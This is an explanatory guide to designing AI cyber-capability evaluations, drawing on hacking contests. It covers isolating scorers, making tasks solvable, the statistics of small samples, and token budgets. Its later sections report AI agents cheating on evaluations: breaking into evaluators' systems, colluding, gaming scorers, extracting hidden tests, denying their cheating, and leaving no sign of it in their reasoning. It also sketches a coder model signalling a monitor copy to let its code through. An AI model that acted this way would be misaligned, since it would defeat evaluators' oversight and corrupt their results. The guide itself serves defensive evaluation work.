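| Submit thousands of inputs that all exploit one flaw | Only one proof of vulnerability counts per program | No extra credit for finding several flaws |
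| Fake teams submit programs with secret flaws, which the main team exploits | Breaking other teams' programs earns nothing extra | No reward for finding flaws in real repairs |
| Fake teams submit attacks only on flaws that the main team has repaired | Entrants' attacks never join the reference set | Repairing a flaw that the organizers had no attack for earns little |
| Fake teams put a secret marker in their attacks, and the main team blocks anything with the marker | The number of attacks a program stops doesn't matter | A program that stops 99 of 100 rival attacks gets the same credit as one that stops none |

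Suppose the security score had instead been the share of all attacks that a program stopped. If the organizers and honest rivals had submitted 14 attacks and fake teams had submitted 86, the main team could have stopped 86% of them without repairing anything. The requirement to stop at least one reference attack prevented this. Even if a program met this requirement, rivals' attacks could change its security score by at most half a point out of 2.

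A competitor complained that some flaws in the first practice event had no reference attack, so repairing them hardly counted. DARPA kept the scoring rule but made sure every flaw in the second practice event had a reference attack. These schemes for scoring without doing the task came from DARPA's own analysis, so they are evidence of what could go wrong, not of what anyone tried.

AI evaluations could face a similar problem when the same model plays several roles. If one copy writes code and another monitors it, the first might include a signal, much like the secret marker, for the second to let the code through. An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing the monitor on attacks written by people and by other models, and by reporting those results separately.

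### Breaking into the organizers' machines

Genovese includes hacking "the wrong thing" among the threats to a fair contest. A team called LC↯BC described doing this. It noticed that the organizers had an account on the game machines, so it monitored the login program on one of them and read the password when somebody logged in. The same password worked on every team's machine, and LC↯BC also got into the scoreboard server. It then left the server and the other teams' machines alone and played on as usual.

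The Order of the Overflow threatens to expel teams that attack its systems and thanks those that report problems. Such a rule is easy to make, but it depends on players being honest or organizers noticing attacks. Using a different password for each machine would have contained this break-in, and keeping administrative logins off machines that the players control would have prevented it.

### What to publish and what to hold back

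Much of the scoring in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was public, although the contest is often used as an example of secret scoring. DARPA published a draft of the formula, invited comments and released the final version in March 2014, more than a year before the qualifier. The formula included how much extra time and memory a repair could use without a penalty. DARPA withheld the code that took the measurements because it knew of no way to keep such code trustworthy once competitors could study it for weaknesses.

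The worry had some basis, because one competitor reported a way to use memory that Linux wouldn't count. DARPA replied that its own system didn't allow this.

But competitors also needed to know exactly what the code measured. Processor time can include the work that the operating system does for a program, but DARPA counted only the program's own work. It explained this in the FAQ in May 2015, shortly before the qualifier. Until then, teams had to infer it, and some inferred wrongly. The surviving documents also leave the baseline unclear. Price and colleagues write that the organizers compared repairs with the original program, but according to the FAQ, they used a human expert's repair.

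The secrecy therefore had a known drawback, and its benefit is hard to establish because nobody can count the tricks it prevented. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) gave competitors a 39-page scoring guide that covers duplicate proofs, automatic verification and audits after each round.

Openness also helps organizers find their own mistakes. After the first practice event, a competitor spotted an error that had inflated several security scores. At DEF CON in 2018, the organizers miscalculated defense points for two days until a team alerted them.

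A good rule for an AI evaluation is to publish whatever an honest entrant needs to choose between two sensible actions, and to withhold whatever would let an entrant skip the work. An agent deciding whether a repair is worth a minute of downtime needs to know how each affects its score, but not which functions the checker will test. The evaluator should publish the scoring formula, the exact quantities it measures, the budget and the penalties, but keep the tasks, flags, hidden tests and reference attacks private.

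One exception is a test of whether a model breaks rules when it thinks nobody is checking. In such a test, the evaluator shouldn't tell the model what the monitoring covers, but can still explain the method to readers afterwards.

When tasks are private, outsiders can't find faulty ones, as they did in τ-bench. Independent reviewers should therefore see the tasks before the test, and the evaluator can publish the tasks once they are no longer in use.

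Secrecy also raises the suspicion that organizers will change something after seeing the results. Five programs in DARPA's qualifier were there only for diagnosis and didn't count. To address this suspicion, DARPA published an encrypted list of them beforehand and released the key later, so anyone could confirm that it had chosen them before the event.

DARPA used a similar method to generate the random numbers that determined the secret data in the final. It chose a phrase and published a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which didn't reveal the phrase but would expose any later change. The seven teams then submitted their own phrases, and a public formula combined all eight into a starting value. Because DARPA had committed to its phrase first, it couldn't steer the result, and the teams couldn't predict the result without knowing that phrase. An evaluator can likewise publish a fingerprint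 of the private tasks before testing any model.

Private conversations with organizers can undermine these safeguards. Players ask questions about a service to extract hints, which people who run major contests call "fuzzing the organizers". To avoid giving hints, the Order of the Overflow answered so tersely that it misled some teams, and it has considered making all questions public. DARPA published every answer to all competitors at once. AI evaluators who answer a developer's questions about a test should likewise share the answers with every developer they test at the same time.

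### Requirements for an AI evaluation

Some of these lessons have direct support from tests of AI agents, while others rest on the similarity between agents and contest players.

| Requirement | Cost | Support for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the scorer out of the agent's reach | More machines, and less feedback for the agent | Evidence: an agent built to exploit scoring programs got 100% on six of eight benchmarks |
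| Separate the runs | Resets, and limits on internet access | Evidence: in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs, agents used accounts and messages that an earlier agent had left online |
| Write down the scope | May exclude realistic attacks | Partial evidence: the institute listed missing prohibitions among several causes of those agents' behavior |
| Give each service its own computing power | Less realistic | Partial evidence: it happened among the automatic systems of 2016, with unknown effect |
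| Create new random flags for every run | Very little | Analogy |
| Charge for wrong answers if guessing is easy | Penalizes honest uncertainty | Analogy |
| Make checks look like ordinary use | Faults become harder to diagnose | Analogy |
| Limit the weight of entrants' attacks on each other | Less credit for new attacks | Analogy, and organizers only anticipated the problem |

Generating new flags at the start of each run takes so little work that it's worth doing even without direct evidence that it's needed. The evaluator should also record which run and machine each flag belongs to. If an agent submits a flag from a different run, the runs weren't properly separated. Disguising the checker takes much more work, so it makes sense to first look for signs that agents treat it differently from other traffic.

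The evaluator should run the scorer on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach. That machine should accept only the agent's answer and send nothing back, except whether the answer was correct if the task requires it. The agent's machine should hold no passwords for the scorer. If the scorer has to inspect the agent's machine, it should examine a copy after the run, since an agent with administrator rights could tamper with any program running on the original.

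The evaluator should tell the agent in writing which machines it may attack and whether it may crash services, deceive people or use what it finds about the test itself. The instructions should also explain how to stop and report that a task seems impossible, so that the agent has an alternative to breaking the rules. An agent can still break a written rule, so the evaluator should block forbidden actions technically wherever possible. For actions that can't be blocked, the evaluator should decide before the first run which ones void a result, and have someone read the record of the run before voiding it.

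## Making sure tasks can be solved and scores repeat

An agent that follows every rule can succeed only if the task has a permitted solution. Contest organizers check for one in advance, because a flaw that nobody can exploit wastes hours of every team's time. They also rehearse the event and try to ensure that repeating the same play would earn the same score.

### A working attack for every flaw

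The Cyber Grand Challenge required each program's author to supply a proof of vulnerability for every planted flaw. For iCTF, Vigna and colleagues advise organizers to write a program that steals the flag from each service. A flaw that looks obvious in the code may be impossible to exploit in the game, for instance if the operating system blocks the attack.

For an AI agent, the equivalent is a reference solution, a script that completes the task from the agent's starting point and submits the flag to the real scorer. The script should have only the access that the agent will have. If it logs in with a password the agent can't find, it doesn't show that the agent could solve the task. Someone who didn't write the task should therefore also solve it using only the agent's instructions, though this takes a lot of work for a range as long as The Last Ones.

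The evaluator should run the script shortly before the first agent starts and again after the last one finishes. If it works the first time but not the second, something broke in between and may have caused some of the agents' failures.

A network without a planned route, such as Zero Energy, can't have a reference solution in advance. Its builders can still confirm that the flag is in place, that the scorer accepts it, and that each machine can reach only the machines it should. The last check might have caught Zero Energy's router error.

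Organizers also need a quick way to repair a service during the game. The iCTF organizers put each service in a standard software package so they could fix and reinstall it if, for example, an unplanned flaw let teams knock it offline. People testing AI agents can do the same, but they should then repeat the earlier runs, because those agents faced a different task.

### Rehearsing the whole event

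Before the Cyber Grand Challenge final, teams could test their programs on a system the organizers called the sparring partner. Price and colleagues explain that it served the same purpose for teams as the practice events before the qualifier. Those events also helped the organizers, because competitors reported mistakes while there was still time to fix them.

An AI evaluator can rehearse the test with a cheap model as the agent. If the test has live opponents, one of them should be a scripted attacker that is certain to break in. The rehearsal then shows whether the game server records a theft correctly. With only two weak agents, there might never be a theft to record.

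A rehearsal also has to be as big as the real event. The iCTF organizers later turned their software into a cloud platform that lets anyone run an attack-defense contest. *Shell We Play A Game?*, by Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, describes a test of the platform with 250 simulated teams, each defending ten services. Every machine had passed its tests, yet the system wrongly reported most of the services as down, because the checker's computer was too slow to finish the roughly 8,800 scripts it had to run each round. With 32 processors instead of 8, it finished most of the time.

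The same thing can happen to an evaluator who tests a task with one agent and then runs 100 agents at once on shared hardware. Commands time out, and the scorer records failures that the model didn't cause. Evaluators should therefore also run the reference solution under full load.

### What went wrong with 317 teams

The real event followed in March 2017, with 317 teams, and was planned to last 24 hours. Shortly after the start, the organizers noticed that many teams could get into two machines, their own and another team's. They had moved the teams' accounts from a registration server to the game server, which gave each team a new number. Players' browsers still held the old number, so a team could also retrieve the login key of whichever team now had that number. A rehearsal that began with registration, as the real event did, might have caught this.

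The organizers couldn't find a way to fix the running game. They started a second copy of everything, which brought the total to nearly 650 machines, and moved the players over during a break after eight hours.

About ten hours later, the central router stopped accepting connections between teams, and the organizers had to end the event early. One team had broken the rules by using nearly all the other teams' machines to flood a single victim with connections that never closed properly. The router kept each connection open until it timed out, and it ran out of room for new ones. In the load test, 249 machines had attacked one, and both the victim and the router had kept working, but Trickel and colleagues hadn't tested this kind of connection. Organizers can rehearse only the failures they anticipate, so they also need monitoring that warns them of others. Trickel and colleagues planned to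 look into adding it.

Their software also tested each new machine automatically and replaced any that failed. This works well for random cloud faults. But when a programmer had broken a service by changing its code, the software kept deleting the machine before the programmer could find the cause. AI evaluators who use automatic replacement should save a copy of a failed machine before replacing it.

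### Tasks that nobody can solve

An unsolvable task can distort an AI test. It lowers the score of an agent that works honestly, and it gives every agent a reason to cheat, since cheating is the only way to get the points.

Suppose 10 of 50 tasks are broken, and two models can each solve 32 of the other 40. If neither cheats, both score 64%. If one also gets credit for 5 broken tasks by cheating, it scores 74% and looks more capable. Without the broken tasks, both would score 80%.

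On the first distortion, AISI warns that bugs sometimes keep agents from solving tasks, so pass rates alone can understate what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, gives an example of the second. AISI had misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

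A mistake in their instructions also led some of the agents that attacked outsiders later that month to believe they had no permitted way to solve their task. Neither case shows how much difference this made, because models also cheat on tasks that can be solved. But evaluators have good reason to check the instructions as carefully as the machines.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 (of 898) that no model had ever solved.

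A task that no model has solved may be impossible or just very hard, and a reference solution is the best way to find out which. Without one, the evaluator should leave the task out of the main score until somebody has solved it legitimately. An evaluator may also include an impossible task on purpose, to see whether an agent reports that it can't be done. The scorer then has to count that report as the correct answer.

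Setup errors can also make a task easier, as the router error did for Zero Energy. A reference solution won't reveal such an error, because the solution still works. A short attack that should fail, such as a direct connection to a protected machine, is a better check.

### Getting the same score twice

The Cyber Grand Challenge organizers wanted rerunning a round with the same inputs to produce the same scores. Any random numbers that the programs and attacks used came from a generator with a known seed. The seed is the number from which the generator calculates its whole sequence, so the same seed always produces the same sequence.

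Timing was much harder to control. For the final, the organizers used wall time, the time that passes on a clock, to measure how much a team's network filter slowed a service. Wall time includes time the program spends waiting for the processor or the network. If a service normally answers in 10 milliseconds, a chance delay of 1 millisecond makes it look 10% slower, which is more than the 5% slowdown teams were allowed without a penalty. The same delay would make a service that takes a second look only 0.1% slower.

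The organizers tried counting the filter's processor cycles instead, but on Linux these counts also varied too much. They got repeatable times by moving all their systems to FreeBSD, another operating system, and carefully adjusting its settings. Price and colleagues advise other organizers to avoid wall time. Where the organizers couldn't make a measurement steady enough, they changed the scoring rule to limit its effect.

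For AI agents, clock time is an even worse measure of effort, because it also depends on how busy the model provider's servers are. Counts of tokens and commands are steadier. An evaluator who wants to know whether defenders would have time to react still has to record the time, but can report it separately from the score.

An evaluator can fix some of the other sources of variation, but has to average over the rest:

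| What varies | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model version, tools, instructions and token budget | Keep them the same in every run |
| Software versions and computing power of the machines | Keep them the same |
| Flags, network addresses and the timing of checks | Use a new seed for each run and record it |
| The model's choices | Repeat the run |
| Live opponents' choices | Repeat the run against several opponents |
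| Which tasks are in the test | Add more tasks |

Evaluators can repeat a test that is unpredictable to the agent if they record the random seed. Trickel and colleagues, for example, randomly varied the length of each round and the timing of each check, partly to disguise the checker. With a recorded seed, an evaluator could replay the same timing after a suspicious result.

Removing all variation between runs would be a mistake, even if it were possible. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and an evaluator exactly replays one successful run, every replay will succeed. The score will be repeatable, but it won't show how often the model succeeds.

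Repeating the same few tasks isn't enough either. Suppose a model always solves half of all possible tasks and never solves the other half. An evaluator who picks 10 tasks at random and runs each 100 times will typically miss the true 50% rate by about 16 percentage points. If the same 1,000 runs are spread evenly across 100 random tasks, the typical error falls to about 5 points.

Some tasks need fewer repeats than others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that ends the runs on a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The reduction may be smaller for long hacking tasks, where evaluators plan only a few runs. The tool also requires extra data when a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, because a rare success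 may be what the evaluator is looking for.

Stopping without such a rule can badly distort a score. If an evaluator runs a model until it first succeeds and reports one success in that many attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% will get a reported rate of 52% on average.

### Twelve out of 12, and three out of 10

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but this doesn't mean that its success rate is 100%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 28% chance of 12 successes in a row (0.9¹²). The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which such a streak would have only a 2.5% chance, with the other 2.5% reserved for the upper end of the interval:

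*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The success rate could therefore be as low as about 74%. Statisticians call this an exact bound because it is calculated directly from the probability of each possible result. The usual shortcut estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results. Every result here was the same, so the shortcut would give an interval from 100% to 100%.

Similarly, a model that failed 12 times out of 12 could still have a success rate of up to 26%. Both bounds apply only to further runs on the same network and under the same conditions.

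When an evaluation has few runs, losing even one can noticeably change the result. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs and that a fault unrelated to the model stopped the other. The lower bound on the model's success rate is about 72% if the lost run is excluded and about 62% if it counts as a failure. Excluding it is reasonable because the model didn't cause the fault, but evaluators should decide how to treat lost runs before they see any results.

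Small numbers of runs are even less useful for comparing models. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |

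The intervals overlap almost completely, so the result can't show which model is better. The two models had five successes between them, and three to two is the most even split possible.

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported new figures of 6 in 10 for a later version of Claude Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Even this difference could easily be luck, since a gap at least as large would appear about 37% of the time if the two models were equally good.

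An evaluator would need about 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 20%. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so that many runs would cost about $49,000 per model. It is usually better not to rank models this close, or to use a measure that gets more information from each run.

Counting the steps completed is one such measure. NIST, the US standards agency, reports results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that American and British evaluators tested together. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The 95% interval for that success rate is 0.3% to 45%, which overlaps with the interval for 3 in 10. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. These averages are much better evidence of a gap than the number of completed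 attacks, although calculating their precision would require the results of each run.

### A score needs its token budget

Even a very large number of runs measures only what a model can do within the token budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that, in tests with the security company Irregular, recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful run until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

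Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. A model could look safe to release at 5% but not at 30%. AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, but enough to show that they rose with the budget.

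AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low token budget affects the longest tasks most. No model it tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The budget also changes the time horizon, a popular measure that AISI defines as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

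The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If an evaluator tested last year's model with 2.5 million tokens and this year's with 50 million, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at the same budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

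That paper also shows that scores depend on how many answers a model can submit, not just how many tokens it can use. Its models could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and letting them try again raised scores on all five benchmarks where the researchers examined this. In one version of the test, a model also learned whether each answer was correct. That feedback is fairly realistic for an attack, since an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, but a programmer who repairs a flaw has no scorer to confirm that the repair is right. Reports should therefore state, with each score, how many answers the agent could submit and what it learned after each one.

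More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, suggests that a plain score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, and that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a ceiling, but a time limit or software that handles long runs badly may also have stopped it.

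To choose a budget, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose the results for one task look like this:

| Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | $40 |
| $10 | 30% | $33 |
| $30 | 33% | $91 |

The middle budget costs the least per success, so it is a good guide to what an ordinary attacker would spend. But evaluators who want to know what a wealthy attacker could do should still test the largest budget, because its success rate is slightly higher.

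A single run with a large token budget is affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An evaluation becomes expensive when it repeats many tasks several times. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with 5 runs of each of 107 tasks at up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to about 27 billion tokens in total. The paper reports that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, so short runs could show early on that a new model is better than the last one. Short runs are much less useful for predicting which hard tasks the new model will be the first to solve. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has become dangerous therefore still needs the long runs.

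## Finding cheating in the runs and reporting the result

Long runs give an agent more time to find a shortcut and leave more text for people to check. Written rules, separate scorers and network controls stop many shortcuts, but designers can't anticipate all of them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends reviewing transcripts, the records of what an agent did in each run. The advice applies to established tests too, because a new model may find a new way to cheat.

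For example, one task in CVE-Bench asked agents to exploit a particular flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead sent the server a continuous stream of random data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server still responded, so GPT-4o got credit without exploiting the flaw. DEF CON's organizers had tried to discourage the same trick in 2002.

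### What counts as cheating

In a July 2026 study of its own hacking tasks, AISI defines cheating as an action that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope, and that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

Some agents that don't cheat also get credit they haven't earned. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven of the software tests it had been asked for and passed, even though it put them in a new file and the grading criteria required an existing one. Another agent downloaded the test file it was supposed to write and reused its details. An evaluator should withdraw the credit in both cases but report only the second as cheating.

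Reviewers need a rule for cases where the agent's purpose is unclear. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, an exploit attempt counts only if the agent carried it out and the commands show its purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts the agent reversed or the system blocked still count. *OWE-Bench* leaves eleven borderline cases out of its count, such as taking measurements with an edited copy of a checker, but lists them with their step numbers so that readers can make their own count.

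### How often models tried

AISI used a language model to monitor the runs. The monitor read the agent's actions and any available reasoning, then labeled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it would miss. All five models in the study tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

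| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 17%, so the differences between the three GPT models could easily be luck if AISI ran the others about as often. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training details matter more.

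AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely flags honest runs. Suppose it flags 80% of cheating runs and 3% of honest ones. A model that cheats in 6% of its runs would then have a reported rate of 7.6% (0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.03). AISI worked to reduce false alarms but doesn't report how often the monitor misses cheating or flags honest runs.

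The rates count attempts to cheat, so they also don't show that AISI's published scores were too high. An agent that tries to cheat may fail, or may go on to solve the task properly. People at AISI read transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and as far as it knows, no model has got away with cheating in those results, though the reviewers could have missed some cases.

CAISI's older runs show that models can try to cheat far more often than they succeed. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking contests, every model tried to guess the flag of at least one puzzle, but no guess worked. Looking up published solutions did work, but CAISI found only four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

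### Asking the model

AISI tried the much easier method of asking each model whether it had cheated. The models didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

An admission is still useful because it tells reviewers where to look, but a denial is weak evidence. Suppose a model cheats in 12 of 100 runs, admits it in 5 of them and makes no false admissions. It denies cheating in the other 95 runs, including 7 in which it cheated. A denial therefore lowers the chance that a run involved cheating only from 12% to about 7%. Questions about facts, such as which machines the agent connected to, are probably better than questions about right and wrong, because reviewers can check the answers against the transcript.

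Reading the model's reasoning has similar limits. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and The Decoder reports that it left no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign that the action was unauthorized. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about whether a step would break the rules, then took a different forbidden step. Reviewers who looked only for suspicious reasoning would miss many of these runs, so they have to check the actions too.

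### Reviewing thousands of runs

Reading a random sample of transcripts is not enough to find rare cheating. If 5 of 500 runs involved cheating, a random sample of 50 has a 59% chance of including none of them. It is better to read the successful runs first, because cheating can inflate a score only where the agent got credit.

Automated review can cover the rest. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each transcript along with the run's score, the intended solution, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages by number. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

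Knowing the intended solution helped the reviewers a lot. Contest organizers hide flags in many odd places, so an honest solution can look like a shortcut to a reviewer that doesn't know where the flag was. CAISI also began with reviewers that reported too many suspected cases, because people can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a case that no reviewer reported. When the reviewers disagreed, CAISI checked whether the rule was unclear.

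Evaluators also need to test their automated reviewers. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares one reviewer's findings with those of another benchmark's auditors, who had decided whether agents trained models on test questions or used a forbidden model. The reviewer flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors considered cheating. It missed one because the record left out the script that prepared the training data, and no reviewer, human or automated, can find an action that isn't in the record. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 59%. Evaluators can get a larger sample by instructing an agent to cheat in extra runs and mixing those transcripts with the others. They should also include honest runs, because a reviewer could catch all the cheating by flagging every run.

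Failed runs are also worth checking, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and nearly all of the model's messages in them were refusals. It used the flag-submission tool to say that it couldn't comply, and called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 runs. AISI concluded that it couldn't judge whether the model could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

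Counting messages was enough to expose that problem. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) offers other ready-made searches, including one for commands that failed because the program wasn't installed. If an agent keeps calling a missing network scanner, its score may reflect the evaluator's setup more than its skill.

### Eleven hours or 270

The score can depend on how reviewers treat the cheating they find. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same kind of agent software.

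METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, in hours of human work, at a success rate of 50% (AISI uses 80%). The same runs gave three very different estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

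The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates them. METR runs each task six times, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For a strong model, the longest tasks largely determine that point. If a model cheats in all six runs of such a task, METR can count them as six failures, count them as six successes or discard them. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no runs left for several of its most informative long tasks.

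METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Its tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours, and only the lowest estimate is below that. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI. This conclusion is reasonable but rests on weaker evidence, since OpenAI supplied the scores and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

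METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If future models seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

### Choosing a counting rule

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and succeeds in 60, but reviewers find that it cheated in 12 of those. It has 48 honest successes and 40 failures, and the score depends on how the evaluator treats the other 12 runs:

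| Rule | Score | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60 / 100 = 60% | The agent could have solved all 12 honestly |
| Count them as failures | 48 / 100 = 48% | It could have solved none of them |
| Exclude them | 48 / 88 = 55% | It would have done as well on them as on the rest |
| Rerun them | Between 48% and 60% | The shortcut is closed and the task is otherwise the same |
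| Report both extremes | 48% to 60% | Nothing about the 12 runs |

Excluding the cheated runs can inflate the score, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Suppose half of the 100 runs were on easy tasks, with 40 successes and no cheating. The hard tasks then account for 8 honest successes, 12 cheated runs and 30 failures. Excluding the 12 cheated runs leaves 50 easy runs and only 38 hard ones, so the score of 55% partly reflects an easier test. Giving the two groups equal weight again lowers the score to about 51%, the average of 80% on easy tasks and 21% on hard ones.

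The evaluator also has to decide what to do with failed attempts to cheat. If the agent tried to cheat in 10 of its 40 failures and the evaluator excludes those runs too, the score becomes 48 / 78, or 62%, which is higher than the score before anyone looked for cheating.

A rerun gives information about whether the agent can solve the task, but only after someone has closed the shortcut. Otherwise the agent may cheat again. The evaluator should also rerun the honest attempts, as after any repair to a task.

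CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs by hand when they are rare and having the scoring system mark them as failures when they are common. The choice hardly matters when cheating is rare. With one cheated run among the 60 successes, counting it as a failure gives a score of 59%, and excluding it gives 59.6%. As with lost runs, evaluators should choose the rule in advance.

How to count cheated runs depends on the claim. To show that a model can do something, the evaluator should count them as failures, since only the 48 honest successes are evidence of that ability. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the evaluator should use the 60% figure, because the agent might have solved the 12 tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut. An agent that broke into the scoring server may have shown more hacking skill than the task required. In either case, the report should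 give both numbers.

More runs don't narrow this gap. With 100 runs, chance makes each score uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. With 10,000 runs, that uncertainty would shrink to about one point, but the scores would still be 12 points apart if the agent kept cheating at the same rate.

### How competition judges decide

Contest judges have to settle disputes before the event ends, and their decisions affect who wins. They also want to discourage cheating, so a penalty can exceed the advantage a team gained. DEF CON's organizers threatened to disqualify teams that sabotaged their own services, and the AI Cyber Challenge could disqualify a system for contacting outside machines without permission.

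Disqualification is a poor way to measure ability because, in the example, it would throw out 48 honest successes along with the 12 cheated ones. A penalty also distorts the measurement: if the agent lost credit for each cheated run plus one additional success, it would score 36%, the same as a weaker agent that never cheated. An evaluator who wants to take a model's honesty into account should publish the rate of cheating next to the score instead of lowering the score.

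In its old prompt for CVE-Bench, CAISI threatened agents with disqualification, saying "you will fail the interview" if they looked up public exploits or extra details about the flaw. It also banned outside information so broadly that agents couldn't download the target's source code, which human researchers often do. The new rules allow downloading the source code but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. An agent that achieves the required effect without using the intended flaw fails only that attempt.

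The six-minute penalty that DEF CON's organizers wrongly imposed in 2020 is a good reason to let the accused side respond before taking points away. A model's own account isn't reliable enough for this, but its developer can look at the evidence and reply. The evaluators should still make the final decision, because the developer has an interest in a good result. A second reviewer who doesn't know which model produced the transcript can help with borderline cases. Evaluators can also record each score change separately with a reason, as the iCTF organizers did, so that readers can undo a decision they disagree with.

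### What the report should contain

A reader who sees only "48%" can't tell what the number means. The table below shows what a short report on the invented evaluation might contain if the evaluation tested break-ins on small office networks.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards off, the model can break into some small office networks that nobody is watching |
| Scope | 20 networks with 5 runs each and one agent setup; no test of avoiding detection |
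| Scoring rule | A run succeeds if the agent submits the flag and followed the rules; 48% succeeded, or 60% if cheating counts; an agent that does nothing scores 0% |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run; unlimited submissions, with feedback on whether each was correct |
| Departures from reality | Nobody responded to alerts and recent updates were missing, so the score is probably too high for a well-run company |
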